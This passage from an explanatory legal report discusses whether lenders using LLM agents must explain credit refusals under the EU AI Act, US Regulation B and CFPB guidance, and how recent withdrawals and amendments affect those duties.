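A company could reply that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems put into service before the new date, unless their design changes significantly from then on. Read literally, this exempts every credit-assessment system in use today until at least December 2027. The exemption explicitly preserves only the bans on certain AI practices, so the company's argument is fairly strong.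 A cautious lender would still answer requests for an explanation now, particularly as the GDPR may require it to.

### Refusing credit in the United States

Since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the detailed rules in Regulation B, these must be the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just tell applicants that they didn't reach its qualifying score, or refer to internal policy.

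The regulation's official interpretations add that the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the real reason isn't on the regulator's sample form, the lender can't tick the closest listed reason instead. The lender must disclose a factor it used, such as the age of a car, even when the applicant won't see why that factor matters. It doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted. US law requires less here than European law, which requires some account of the procedure.

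These rules date from a time when lenders used scorecards, which give every factor a known number of points. An LLM agent has no such list. It arguably considers everything in the file, but a lender can't send an applicant the whole file as its principal reasons. If a US lender's agent behaved like the one in the phone example, a notice that named only the late payment would leave out the address, which was the main reason. The lender can't rely on the agent's own account to decide which factors to list, so it would need tests like the reruns.

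The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has changed its tone on AI more than once. Reg Report's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) quotes a blog post in which the agency found "built-in flexibility" in the rules. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was far stricter. It said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own system is no defence. In a footnote, the agency warned that methods which explain a model's output afterwards only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate them. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) repeated the point about sample forms for lenders that use AI.

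Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where this reduced the burden on companies. It also said that it was cutting back its enforcement and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) emphasises that the notice doesn't question the content or conclusions of any of the documents. That goes slightly too far, because the notice does criticise one of them, an opinion about bank fees for information requests, but not the two circulars on credit refusals. Kolodziej and Chastain (2025) are gloomier, arguing in *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal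 Deepens Industry Uncertainty* that the withdrawal makes the industry less certain.

The consumer lawyers have the better argument about the duty to give reasons. The circulars interpreted the statute, the regulation and the official interpretations, and the agency withdrew none of those. The official interpretations also have a legal status that the circulars lacked. CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014) explains that following them in good faith protects a lender from civil liability. Kolodziej and Chastain's worry is more convincing about enforcement, because a lender can no longer tell how strictly the agency would treat an inaccurate notice. State attorneys general and other federal regulators keep their own powers.

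*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a fraud-prevention company, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" that restates the duty. The circular appears to be unconfirmed, and lenders shouldn't rely on it. Its number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn 2022 circular, so Liput may have confused the two.

The agency did amend Regulation B in 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the changes took effect on 21 July and removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others. None of the three changes Cooley lists concerns the statement of reasons. If an agent's use of addresses happened to exclude mostly one ethnic group, that effect alone would no longer breach Regulation B. The lender would still have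 to tell each applicant that the address was a principal reason for the refusal, and this notice may now be one of the few ways outsiders can discover the pattern.

### Banks and the risks of their models

US banks also have guidance on testing and supervising the models they use, and the three main federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 version in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

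The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no underlying statistical or economic theory. Suppose a bank's LLM agent reads a conventional credit score, decides whether to lend, and passes its answer through a rule check. The guidance covers the score but not the agent, and probably not the check. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that banks must now work out the risks of agentic AI for themselves. The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, which could eventually lead to new guidance. Regulation B still requires the bank to give a refused applicant the actual reasons, whether they came from the score, the agent or the rules.
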